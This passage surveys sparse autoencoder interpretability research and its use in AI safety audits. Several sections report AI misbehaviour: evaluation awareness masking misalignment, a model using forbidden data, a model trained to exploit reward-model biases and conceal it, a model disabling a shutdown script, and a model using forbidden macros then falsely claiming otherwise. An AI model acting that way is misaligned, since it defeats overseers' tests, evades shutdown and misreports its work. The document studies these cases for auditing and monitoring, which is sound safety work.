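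Anyone with labeled data can also train a probe or compute a difference-in-means direction. An SAE that relies on labels for a concept people can already name is therefore another supervised method and has to be compared with these alternatives.

If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a latent for the right concept, it should need fewer examples than a linear probe and be less likely to learn accidental patterns. In principle, 17 yes-or-no answers could single out the right latent in a dictionary of 131,072 (2¹⁷), while a linear probe on Gemma-2-2B has to learn 2,304 weights. This reasoning motivated the tests with scarce data and unfamiliar requests, but on average the advantage did not appear, even though Kantamneni and colleagues tested with as few as two training examples. The most likely reason is that the right latent often doesn't exist, or misses some cases, such as the French for "living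 room".

The exceptions are too varied to dismiss as luck. SAEs helped with translated prompts, personal data outside English-only text, and unfamiliar jailbreaks. In all three cases, the data in use may differ from the training data. But SAEs lost to ordinary probes on the unfamiliar requests in DeepMind's test and on the eight shifted data sets, so nobody can yet predict when they will help. SAEs rarely win when the target concept is known and labelled examples are available, so in those cases it makes sense to try a probe first for detection, or a prompt first for steering.

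## Google DeepMind's decision to deprioritise the work in 2025

On 26 March 2025, Smith and colleagues published their result on harmful requests and announced that their team at Google DeepMind would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being. Their claim was narrower than the conclusion many readers drew, that SAEs don't work. They spent much of the post on how to judge a research method before anyone can use it for its real purpose.

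### The "something new today" test

By March 2025 the team thought that current SAEs were clearly far from capturing a model's own concepts, and it was unsure whether a definite set of such concepts exists. Despite their known defects, SAEs could still give a picture of a model that is useful for safety. Nobody can test this directly, because the models that matter most don't exist yet.

Smith and colleagues therefore adopted a substitute test, reasoning that if SAEs would eventually help with hard safety problems, they should already let researchers do something new. The team wanted a task that it could measure objectively, that other people cared about, and on which SAEs might have an edge. Even if SAEs didn't beat a strong baseline, coming close while working in a clearly different way would have been a good sign.

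A young method could lose to simple tools for years and then overtake them, which is a weak point in the case for deprioritising SAEs. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours later in 2025 that a technique that will be useful in two years is probably good for something now, so losing to simple baselines is a warning. He granted that SAEs might match probes in a year and far surpass them a year later, but considered this more or less unfalsifiable. His team also had less reason to wait than some others. In December, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers wrote that they wanted their work to be useful within about ten years, and they gave extra weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would arrive in two to five.

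### Why one result was not enough

The team found its own result disheartening, but would not have deprioritised the work on that basis alone, because detecting harmful requests might have been a poor task for SAEs. A single success would also have proved little, since it might not have carried over to other tasks or justified the effort of training SAEs.

Similar results from other researchers on different tasks persuaded the team. Kantamneni and colleagues had studied detection in difficult conditions, Farrell and colleagues had studied removing knowledge, and Wu and colleagues had studied steering. The few successes against clear baselines, such as suppressing regular expressions, were mostly in niche settings. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing uses should not have been so hard to find.

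The pattern across the studies is stronger evidence than any single result. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a transformative method would beat the baseline on half of all well-chosen tasks, and a modestly useful one on a tenth. One loss multiplies the odds that the method is transformative by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, which is weak evidence. Four independent losses cut the odds about tenfold. The four actual studies were not fully independent, however. Arthur Conmy worked on both the unlearning paper and DeepMind's test, and three of the four studies used Gemma Scope dictionaries, so any defect in those dictionaries counted against SAEs more than once.

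In an exchange on X that Sam Marks copied to the forum, Nanda wrote that he had also considered the known defects of sparse autoencoders, including absorption, missing features, and latents that fail to activate on text where they should. He added that his team disagreed about how much weight to give its own experiment.

### What the team decided

The team deprioritised its own work on understanding and improving SAEs. It planned instead to explore ways of identifying differences between two versions of a model, and to study models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. It would still use SAEs as a tool, particularly for investigating strange behaviour and finding flaws in data.

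Smith and colleagues wrote that they had not committed to abandoning SAEs, and did not think SAEs were useless or that nobody should work on them. They might return to the work if they found an important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the core defects. They advised researchers still working on SAEs to spend less time on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on what limits SAEs in practical tasks. They also thought it worthwhile to look for ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with much less compute.

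The DeepMind team was more tentative about other groups' work, speculating that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested in SAEs". Such a large investment, they reasoned, had made most sense when it still seemed possible that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability. They did not estimate the right level of investment. They were also pessimistic about transcoders and about crosscoders, which are SAEs that take input from several layers or several models at once.

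The post also included new SAE methods, such as an extra penalty on latents that fire on more than about a tenth of tokens, because such latents are often hard to interpret. An average interpretability score can hide them. An SAE could have a huge number of readable latents for specific word pairs, rely on a much smaller number of unreadable ones for nearly all of its reconstruction, and still score well. The team therefore recommended weighting each latent's score by how often it fires. When a reader questioned the penalty, a team member replied that they would probably have checked it more thoroughly if they had been continuing with SAE work.

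### Was it a fair test of SAEs?

Marks, by then at Anthropic, thought the experiment provided little evidence about SAEs in particular, because even a perfect SAE might not help a sparse probe generalise better than a dense one. In Marks's view, the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If they don't, that is a limitation of interpretability in general. Marks was also disappointed by the practical tasks researchers had been choosing, because few of them gave interpretability a realistic chance of making a difference.

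Nanda replied that he would have been happy with a slightly lower score, but that a clear gap meant the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, whatever the reason. Conmy, a co-author of the post, had also become less optimistic about interpretability as a whole and had moved mostly to other work.

Marks and the team disagreed less about the test. Marks had long thought that if interpretability would ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. This is close to the team's reasoning. Marks also accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts had good reason to be disappointed.

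### The December 2025 essay

At the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind's team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, giving up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks in favour of whatever work would best help AGI go well. SAEs were its main example of what had gone wrong. The team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 and could have learned much faster by measuring progress on practical tasks instead of sparsity and reconstruction.

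The researchers still considered SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody expected, but they thought that building a data set works better when the target is known. They doubted they could have reached this view with any confidence without testing SAEs on practical tasks.

The DeepMind team's newest evidence came from Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but only because the model had become good at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction representing this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. The DeepMind team would certainly have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier. The team noted that the direction might itself contain concepts related to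 misalignment, so that subtracting it caused some of the behaviour it seemed to reveal, though the team doubted this.

The team now wanted every project to have a proxy task, its new name for a downstream task that also tracks progress towards a larger safety goal. Researchers could still follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, but then had to look for a task that would confirm their findings. If they didn't find one, they could extend the period only once.

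They were also to try the simplest methods first. For example, to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so the team did not need to examine its activations.

The researchers acknowledged that proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that catches only open admissions could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The essay's leading success, the Sonnet steering, came from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which works rather differently. That team finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check and is wary of focusing on them earlier. The DeepMind researchers thought Lindsey's team could work with looser rules because it has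 early access to new models and unusually good judgement.

### Gemma Scope 2

Less than three weeks later, on 19 December, Google DeepMind published what it called the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2, in three sizes | Gemma 3, in five sizes from 270M to 27B |
| Layers | All in the two smaller models, three in the largest | All in every model |
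| Chat versions | A few SAEs for the 9B model | A fine-tuned version of every dictionary |
| Main tools | SAEs | SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders |
| Data stored | About 20 pebibytes | About 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much |

The new dictionaries addressed several known defects. The team used Matryoshka training to reduce absorption, and a stronger form of the March penalty eliminated latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. The team trained the chat versions on real replies from Gemma models, data that the SAEs in the harmful-request test had originally lacked.

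The transcoders serve a different purpose from SAEs. A transcoder takes the input x to a layer's block of neurons and predicts the block's output y. The version in this release computes

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec + W_skip x

and training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖². The last term copies whatever part of the computation is linear, which leaves the latents z free to represent the rest. If researchers hold attention fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on another is linear. They can therefore trace which latents contributed to an answer and draw the result as a graph.

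Google DeepMind's technical paper on Gemma Scope 2, dated 16 September, presents the release as a response to a surge of work that used SAEs to study model behaviour and trace circuits. Callum McDougall and his co-authors noted that good dictionaries are still expensive to train compared with probes and steering vectors. They were interested in circuits and in debugging strange behaviour, but "less excited" about new SAE designs. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, posted on 22 December, the team repeated that it had deprioritised fundamental research on such tools and hoped they would still be useful to others. In its own blog post, the company left out the change of priorities and discussed speeding up defences against jailbreaks, made-up answers and flattery.

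The release is consistent with the March decision, which kept SAEs as a tool and stopped only the effort to improve them as a research goal. It is harder to reconcile with the December essay, which said its lessons probably applied to transcoders and crosscoders too. The technical paper evaluates the dictionaries on reconstruction, sparsity, automated interpretation and the size of circuit graphs, but never compares them with a simple baseline on a practical task. It lists that comparison as an open problem for others, as the first Gemma Scope paper had done 16 months earlier.

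### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic continued with dictionary learning but used it more to trace computations than to list concepts. Its cross-layer transcoders let one latent contribute to the outputs of several layers, so a concept that persists through the model doesn't need a new latent in each layer. DeepMind confirmed in its tests for Gemma Scope 2 that this gives smaller graphs than separate transcoders. Conmy called Anthropic's results exciting in March 2025, but still thought SAEs were underperforming relative to the field's investment. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that transcoders were "ludicrously expensive", even compared with SAEs.

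Gao, an OpenAI researcher and first author of the GPT-4 paper, defended the goal of full understanding that DeepMind had dropped. Writing in a personal capacity in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao argued that full understanding is more likely than a quick fix to carry over to future AI systems, because people who know why a method works can see when it will fail. Gao's team had begun training models whose weights are mostly zero, so that each part connects to few others. The team could explain a simple behaviour in these models with about six neurons and attention channels. In 2022, researchers had needed more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each to explain a behaviour of similar complexity in an ordinary model.

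The comparison is uneven, because the OpenAI team built new models that were easier to understand, and Gao conceded that the approach can't itself scale to the most capable models. A commenter doubted that anyone could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Other readers criticised the pragmatic side. One thought DeepMind's way of choosing projects would discourage major discoveries, and asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, published on 18 December in reply to both essays, argued that each side was right about something important but missed something.

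### The charge of overcorrection

agarriga, the blogger who thought the field had overcorrected, identified the March post as the turning point, but described the team as stopping work on SAEs and switching to probes. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people often misread the post in this way. He was partly responsible, since he had written it "slightly provocatively" to help shift the field's attention. By the time of the interview he thought the field had corrected a fair bit.

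agarriga's case for continuing was that SAEs already find many interpretable concepts and are the best attempt so far at breaking down what a model represents. Poor reconstruction need not ruin an analysis, because researchers can add the SAE's error to a circuit as a separate node. If that node turns out to matter, they know the SAE has missed something relevant. He also expected automated interpretation to improve as language models get better at writing descriptions. But he admitted that SAEs had not helped his own research at all, and most of his hope rested on future designs.

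According to Nanda, one argument from people more optimistic than he was is that the field's crucial problem is discovering the unexpected. He said that anyone who had only ever wanted to do that should be much happier with how SAEs had turned out, though he thought the field had still focused on them too heavily.

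## Safety uses where sparse autoencoders kept their value

Even researchers who had lost faith in SAEs mostly agreed that they could help people discover things nobody had thought to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) generalized this in *Position*, arguing that SAEs may do worse than other tools at acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. Detection, steering and unlearning start with a concept someone has already named, while discovery starts with a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and searches for the concept that answers it.

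An "unknown" concept in this sense can be perfectly familiar. A researcher may know all about surprise without knowing that it predicts clicks.

Peng and colleagues point out that errors do less harm in discovery. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that surprising headlines get more clicks, the researcher can have a language model label every headline for surprise and test the idea without using the latent again. A latent that misses half of the surprising headlines would make a bad detector, but it could still lead to a true hypothesis.

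The rule came after the results it explains, and it rests mainly on two negative papers and two positive ones. It also doesn't settle whether a simpler method would have led to the same discovery, which is hard to check in hindsight because anyone can build a probe for a concept once someone has identified it. The most informative tests apply several methods to the same question before anyone knows the answer, but researchers have run few of them.

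### Hypotheses about collections of text

In one of these tests, Movva and co-workers looked for concepts that predict a measured outcome, such as a news headline's engagement or a congressional speaker's party. They trained an SAE on text embeddings (vectors that each represent a whole text), picked the latents that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more engagement.

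Peng and colleagues compared using an SAE to generate hypotheses with asking a language model for them, and with using topic models, counts of short phrases, and the embedding's own coordinates in place of latents. They report that the SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than any of these, and that human raters found them more helpful. The coordinates are an easy baseline, much like single neurons, but people would otherwise use language models and topic models for this job. This makes the result one of the better ones for SAEs on any task, though Peng and colleagues also advocate the method.

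Movva and co-workers applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the human preference data that companies use to train chatbots, and found that raters often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability. Other researchers used SAEs to find differences between versions of a model. For example, they found that a larger version of the open model OLMo 2 was better than a smaller one at using archaic spellings in historical texts, which few people would have thought to test.

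The evidence that SAEs help find flaws in labelled data sets is weaker, since logistic regression also revealed the two flaws that Kantamneni's team had found with SAEs. But the team already knew about the flaws when it ran the regression, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone would have noticed them with regression alone.

### Planning ahead in a poem

The other positive result that Peng and colleagues relied on was about how a model works. It came from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a set of case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The paper appeared on 27 March 2025, the day after Google DeepMind's team announced its change of priorities. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents to draw attribution graphs, in which each node is a latent active on a particular prompt and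 each link shows how strongly one latent affects another. They removed the unimportant parts, grouped related latents by hand, and tested the resulting explanation by changing activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

In one case, Haiku was given a line ending in "grab it" and wrote a rhyming second line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, although the researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed these latents at the line break and added one for "green", the likely last word changed. The same edit at other positions had no effect.

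A linear probe at the line break might have detected the coming rhyme, but only if somebody had already suspected it was there. The researchers expected the model to improvise, so this is a good example of a discovery. The poem alone couldn't have shown whether the model planned the rhyme, because a model that improvises well could write the same line.

It is less clear how often the method works. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and they depended on a transcoder that took a lot of compute to train and on a lot of skilled work to read the graphs.

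### Known and unknown people, films and songs

Google DeepMind's team also counts it as a discovery that models represent whether they know facts about something. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this in Gemma 2 with the Gemma Scope dictionaries. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each latent:

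score = share of known entities on which it fires − share of unknown entities on which it fires

They scored each latent on four types of entity and chose the one whose lowest score was highest. This latent fired on known entities of all four types. They then reversed the subtraction to find a latent for unknown entities, which fired on the invented film "20 Angry Men" but not on "12 Angry Men".

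Amplifying the unknown-entity latent made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse to answer about a famous player. Amplifying the known-entity latent could make the model invent facts about a nonexistent player. A likely mechanism is that the parts of the model that retrieve facts about an entity attended less to its name when the unknown-entity latent was high.

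This finding helps explain why models make things up, but it is weaker evidence for the value of SAEs. The researchers had labelled known and unknown entities before they chose a latent, so they could also have trained a probe or subtracted one group's average activation from the other's. Their main steering comparison was with random latents. Gottesman and Geva had already shown in 2024 that probes on an entity's activations could help predict how accurately a model answers questions about it. The SAE made it easy to find one direction that worked for all four types of entity, but a probe trained on three types and tested on the fourth would have been a natural comparison.

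### Persona latents behind emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Betley and co-workers found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it by fine-tuning on several kinds of bad advice and used an SAE to find out what had changed inside the model.

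In "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment," OpenAI researchers recorded the activity of 2.1 million sparse autoencoder latents on 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning, and ranked them by how much their activity had increased. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The strongest usually fired on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Many of the other nine were related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

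This suggested that GPT-4o learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, which would explain why the model's bad behavior spreads beyond the kind of advice it was trained on.

Simpler methods can find parts of this. Working at about the same time on a different model, Soligo and colleagues subtracted the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction also caused misalignment, and removing it reduced misalignment. Reading a model's written reasoning helped too. After OpenAI rewarded its reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers, the model sometimes wrote that it was playing a "bad boy" character. Fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of the misalignment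 without any use of interpretability.

But an average difference is a single direction with no description, while the SAE separated several characters and supplied example texts showing what each was like. Wang and colleagues wrote that they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods. They didn't run a timed comparison, but their experience is still some evidence because they tried both.

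They also tested the toxic persona latent as an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But the team already knew what to monitor by then, so a direction like Soligo's might have given the same warning.

Wang and colleagues also ran a check that was closer to discovery, repeating the ranking with only the fine-tuning data and without the prompts designed to reveal misalignment. The four main persona latents were still among the top 100, and someone who read those 100 descriptions might well have noticed the problem. But the team already knew the model was misaligned, and they described their case as a relatively straightforward audit.

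### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic also used SAEs in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become good at recognising tests. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, researchers found that latents related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, fired more often as training went on.

One latent, labelled "fake or suspicious content", became considerably more active on honeypot prompts, which give a model an opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a scenario in which the model was competing to build the best content filter and had access to user data marked "do not use". The model normally left the data alone, but when researchers inhibited the latent, it used the data and wrote that it was violating the policy. Across many scenarios, inhibiting representations of this kind made unethical behaviour more common, though no more common than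 in earlier Claude models.

The latents explained only a little of the model's ordinary behaviour. Researchers checked whether the activity of four such latents predicted which of 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model were misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the latents did only slightly better than chance.

Sonnet 4.5 often said that it recognised tests, so learning this did not require an SAE. The final version said so too often for the same analysis, which needed enough responses without such remarks. SAEs were useful for showing which internal representations had grown during training and might be holding back bad behaviour, but they were no better at suppressing the awareness of being tested than the direction from one pair of contrasting prompts. This fits the rule that Peng and colleagues proposed, since anyone who knows that the problem is evaluation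 awareness can write such a pair.

### A game with a hidden motive

In the cases from OpenAI and Anthropic, the researchers knew from the start what was wrong with the model. Marks and co-workers designed a harder test in 2025. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden motive, and teams of researchers who didn't know the motive tried to uncover it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues later used the same model, and their 2026 paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explains how it acquired the motive.

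Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The researchers wrote fake documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. They included these documents in a chatbot's training text, then trained the chatbot to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. Investigators could easily notice that it put chocolate in odd places, but to win they had to find the single motive behind all the odd behaviour, which was to please the reward model.

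Some of the human teams used SAEs to identify the problem and trace it to the training data. Google DeepMind's team lists this result among the discoveries that made SAEs worthwhile. But the fake documents described the motive almost explicitly, and investigators with access to the training data could search for them.

Later experiments suggest that the SAE's training data mattered a great deal. Bricken and co-workers replaced the human investigators with AI agents, which could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model but failed with one whose training text left out the fake documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that SAEs might be a complicated way of searching for incriminating text.

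Ordinary text search is the obvious baseline, and it did very well. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let agents search only the first stage of the training data, the agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all of the data did worse because they tended to look in the later stages, where they expected misalignment to come from. SAEs would be more valuable if no document gave the motive away, but they have not yet helped in that setting.

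### Natural language autoencoders

The method that did help there was a new competitor. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, also compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but does so through a written description instead of a short list of active latents. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer, V, turns an activation h into text, and the reconstructor, R, turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

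‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction. Nothing in the loss requires the descriptions to be true or even readable, so both are first trained on summaries written by another Claude model. Without this step, the verbalizer produces nonsense. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance.

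Researchers read NLA descriptions as ordinary prose, without looking up what a latent means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. The team also repeated the rhyming experiment on Opus 4.6 and again found "rabbit" at the line break.

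Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs with SAEs directly in the auditing game. They trained both on generic text without the fake documents, then gave them to an agent that could also talk to the target model. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data found the motive 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the test. They gave agents latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model's biases.

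The comparison counts against SAEs as discovery tools, but it has limits. The NLA began as a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study, whereas the SAE had to learn every latent from generic text. An auditor with access to the model could use this advantage, but it may be smaller for a motive absent from the model's training data. The game also involves only one artificial model, and even the NLA failed more than five times out of six. Results also depended on the layer, as NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

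NLAs can produce false descriptions, a fault SAEs mostly lack. A description may mention a king or a quotation that appears nowhere in the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved, so a better reconstruction score doesn't guarantee truth, just as it didn't for SAEs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust broad themes and repeated claims over single details, and to check important findings with another method.

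In the audit of Opus 4.6, the team used an older method, the attribution graph, to check a newer one, NLA descriptions. A rigged calculator had returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. In the attribution graph, latents for numbers ending in 91 were active from the start and outweighed those for the tool's answer.

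### SAEs in the 2026 audits

SAEs also need much less compute than NLAs, so they can process far more text. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, which makes it impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Anthropic still used SAEs in this way in 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. Some of its latents are labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Another part of the summary, *Section 4b*, describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and used latents associated with reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), deception, evaluation awareness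 and distress.

The same audit used NLAs on individual cases. In one, Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade macros, then added a line to its script stating that it had not used one. The NLA descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned.

Probes usually do better than SAEs at monitoring for concepts that people can already name, such as deception or reward hacking. SAEs probably still appeal for this work because they don't need a new data set for each concept. Good examples of real deception are hard to collect, so an existing latent may be useful even if a well-trained probe would be more accurate. An investigator can also check which other latents were active in a flagged transcript, and may find something that no probe was trained to detect.

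## What the effort displaced and what it left behind

How much the SAE boom displaced depends on what researchers would otherwise have done with the 400 to 2,000 researcher-months they spent on it. Linear probes and contrastive steering vectors were available before it began. Two more ambitious alternatives, decomposing a model's weights and training models with very few connections, produced their main results from 2025 onwards. Researchers could also have kept studying neurons, and by late 2026 several groups thought the field had been wrong to give up on them.

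### Probes and steering vectors

Neither linear probes nor contrastive steering with difference-in-means directions was new in 2023. By 2021, Ravichander et al. had already criticised how people interpreted probes, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) notes. For steering, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) cites two papers from 2023. Both methods have since done well. Even agarriga, who defends SAEs, thinks probes are extremely good at detecting strategic lies. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a single pair of contrasting prompts gave the best steering direction.

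The boom didn't stop anyone from using methods such as probes, but it probably slowed their improvement. The stronger probe that Kantamneni's team built in early 2025 used only technology that already existed in 2023. But probe research could hardly have made good use of hundreds of researcher-months. The probe in Google DeepMind's test already scored 0.999, and a better one wouldn't help researchers find concepts they hadn't thought of. Moving a few researcher-months to probes in 2023 would probably have brought most of the benefit.

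### Decomposing weights

An SAE breaks up what a model represents at one moment. Weight decomposition breaks up the parameters that do the computing, because, as Goodfire explains, reading a model's activations doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced them. In recent versions, each weight matrix becomes a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Piece c reads its input along the direction v_c and writes the result along u_c. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and only a few should matter for any one input. Researchers train a second network to estimate each piece's importance for a given input. They then remove random amounts of the supposedly unimportant pieces and penalise any change in the model's output.

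Lee Sharkey, who had led the first SAE report, helped to start this work. According to agarriga, Sharkey's group gave up on SAEs for theoretical reasons. An AXRP podcast episode, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), still introduced him as best known for SAEs. The first method came from Apollo Research in January 2025. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) looked for the simplest pieces that would reproduce a network. By June, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) called that method impractical because it needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings, and proposed the random removals as a replacement.

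Both papers dealt mainly with toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, May 2026) decomposed a small language model. Its method removes random combinations of pieces, and also the combination whose removal does the most damage. The targeted removal matters when two pieces can do the same job, since random removal seldom takes out both completely. The paper's announcement stresses that the method can handle attention layers, where SAEs and transcoders had struggled. The method may still fail to separate circuits that are active on nearly every token.

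The first of these papers came out two months before Google DeepMind's announcement, so the boom did not prevent the work. Sharkey and his colleagues might have started sooner without the boom, but they drew on their experience of how SAEs fail.

### Training models with few connections

Leo Gao, who had led the work on GPT-4's SAE, took a different approach at OpenAI. His team trained models that resemble GPT-2, except that most of their weights are zero, so each neuron connects to a few dozen others instead of thousands. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (November 2025) describes how one of these models closes a string in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark.

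In the circuit, one first-layer neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. Ten layers later, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit still worked when the team deleted the rest of the model, and deleting the circuit's few connections made the model fail. Few SAE studies have explained a behaviour this completely.

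OpenAI's weight-sparse models are small and inefficient to train, and much of what they compute remains unexplained. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable, although larger models improve this trade-off. OpenAI hopes either to train sparse models more efficiently or to extract sparse circuits from ordinary models. Until one of these works, the method can't replace SAEs for studying a model that a company already uses. Starting this work earlier might have helped, but there is no evidence of how much.

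### The challenge from neurons

The most serious alternative also casts doubt on the field's reasons for turning to SAEs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata helped produce that evidence at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire.

A famous neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese summary of Cammarata's essay, reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and jets of water from a fireboat, while round shapes suppress it. In another example, the network seemed to store information about cars among neurons for dogs. Cammarata's team concluded that these neurons detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical.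 The earlier interpretation was partly a result of the researchers' method, which generated images to excite a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training data had far more dogs than cars, so the generated images tended to turn into dogs.

The essay also reports an experiment in which Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The ten neurons came to cover broader concepts, such as curves at any angle, whereas each should have become a mixture of unrelated things if superposition were the explanation. This result is compatible with the toy networks that stored five features in two dimensions, because those features were unrelated by design, while real images contain many similar features that a network can merge.

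For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative activations, and each adds a multiple of one fixed vector w to the residual stream:

contribution = a(x) w, where a(x) = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU, and g and u are the neuron's two input templates. u · x can be positive or negative, so a neuron can add or subtract w, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". The audit estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, Cammarata's automated project at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

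Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how far one looks into weak activations. A neuron that began by detecting "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which he counts as expanding into related patterns. That is reasonable here, but people are good at finding links, so the 90% figure would mean little if a judge could connect randomly chosen examples just as easily.

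### The companion study and its baselines

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons.

They first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. They then traced which parts of the model drove each neuron and which parts used its output, and grouped its firings by what they did. Most neurons had a single group or one far more important than the rest, though some were polysemantic. Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. A judge model given the description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron from its description repaired 73% of the repairable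 damage caused by switching it off.

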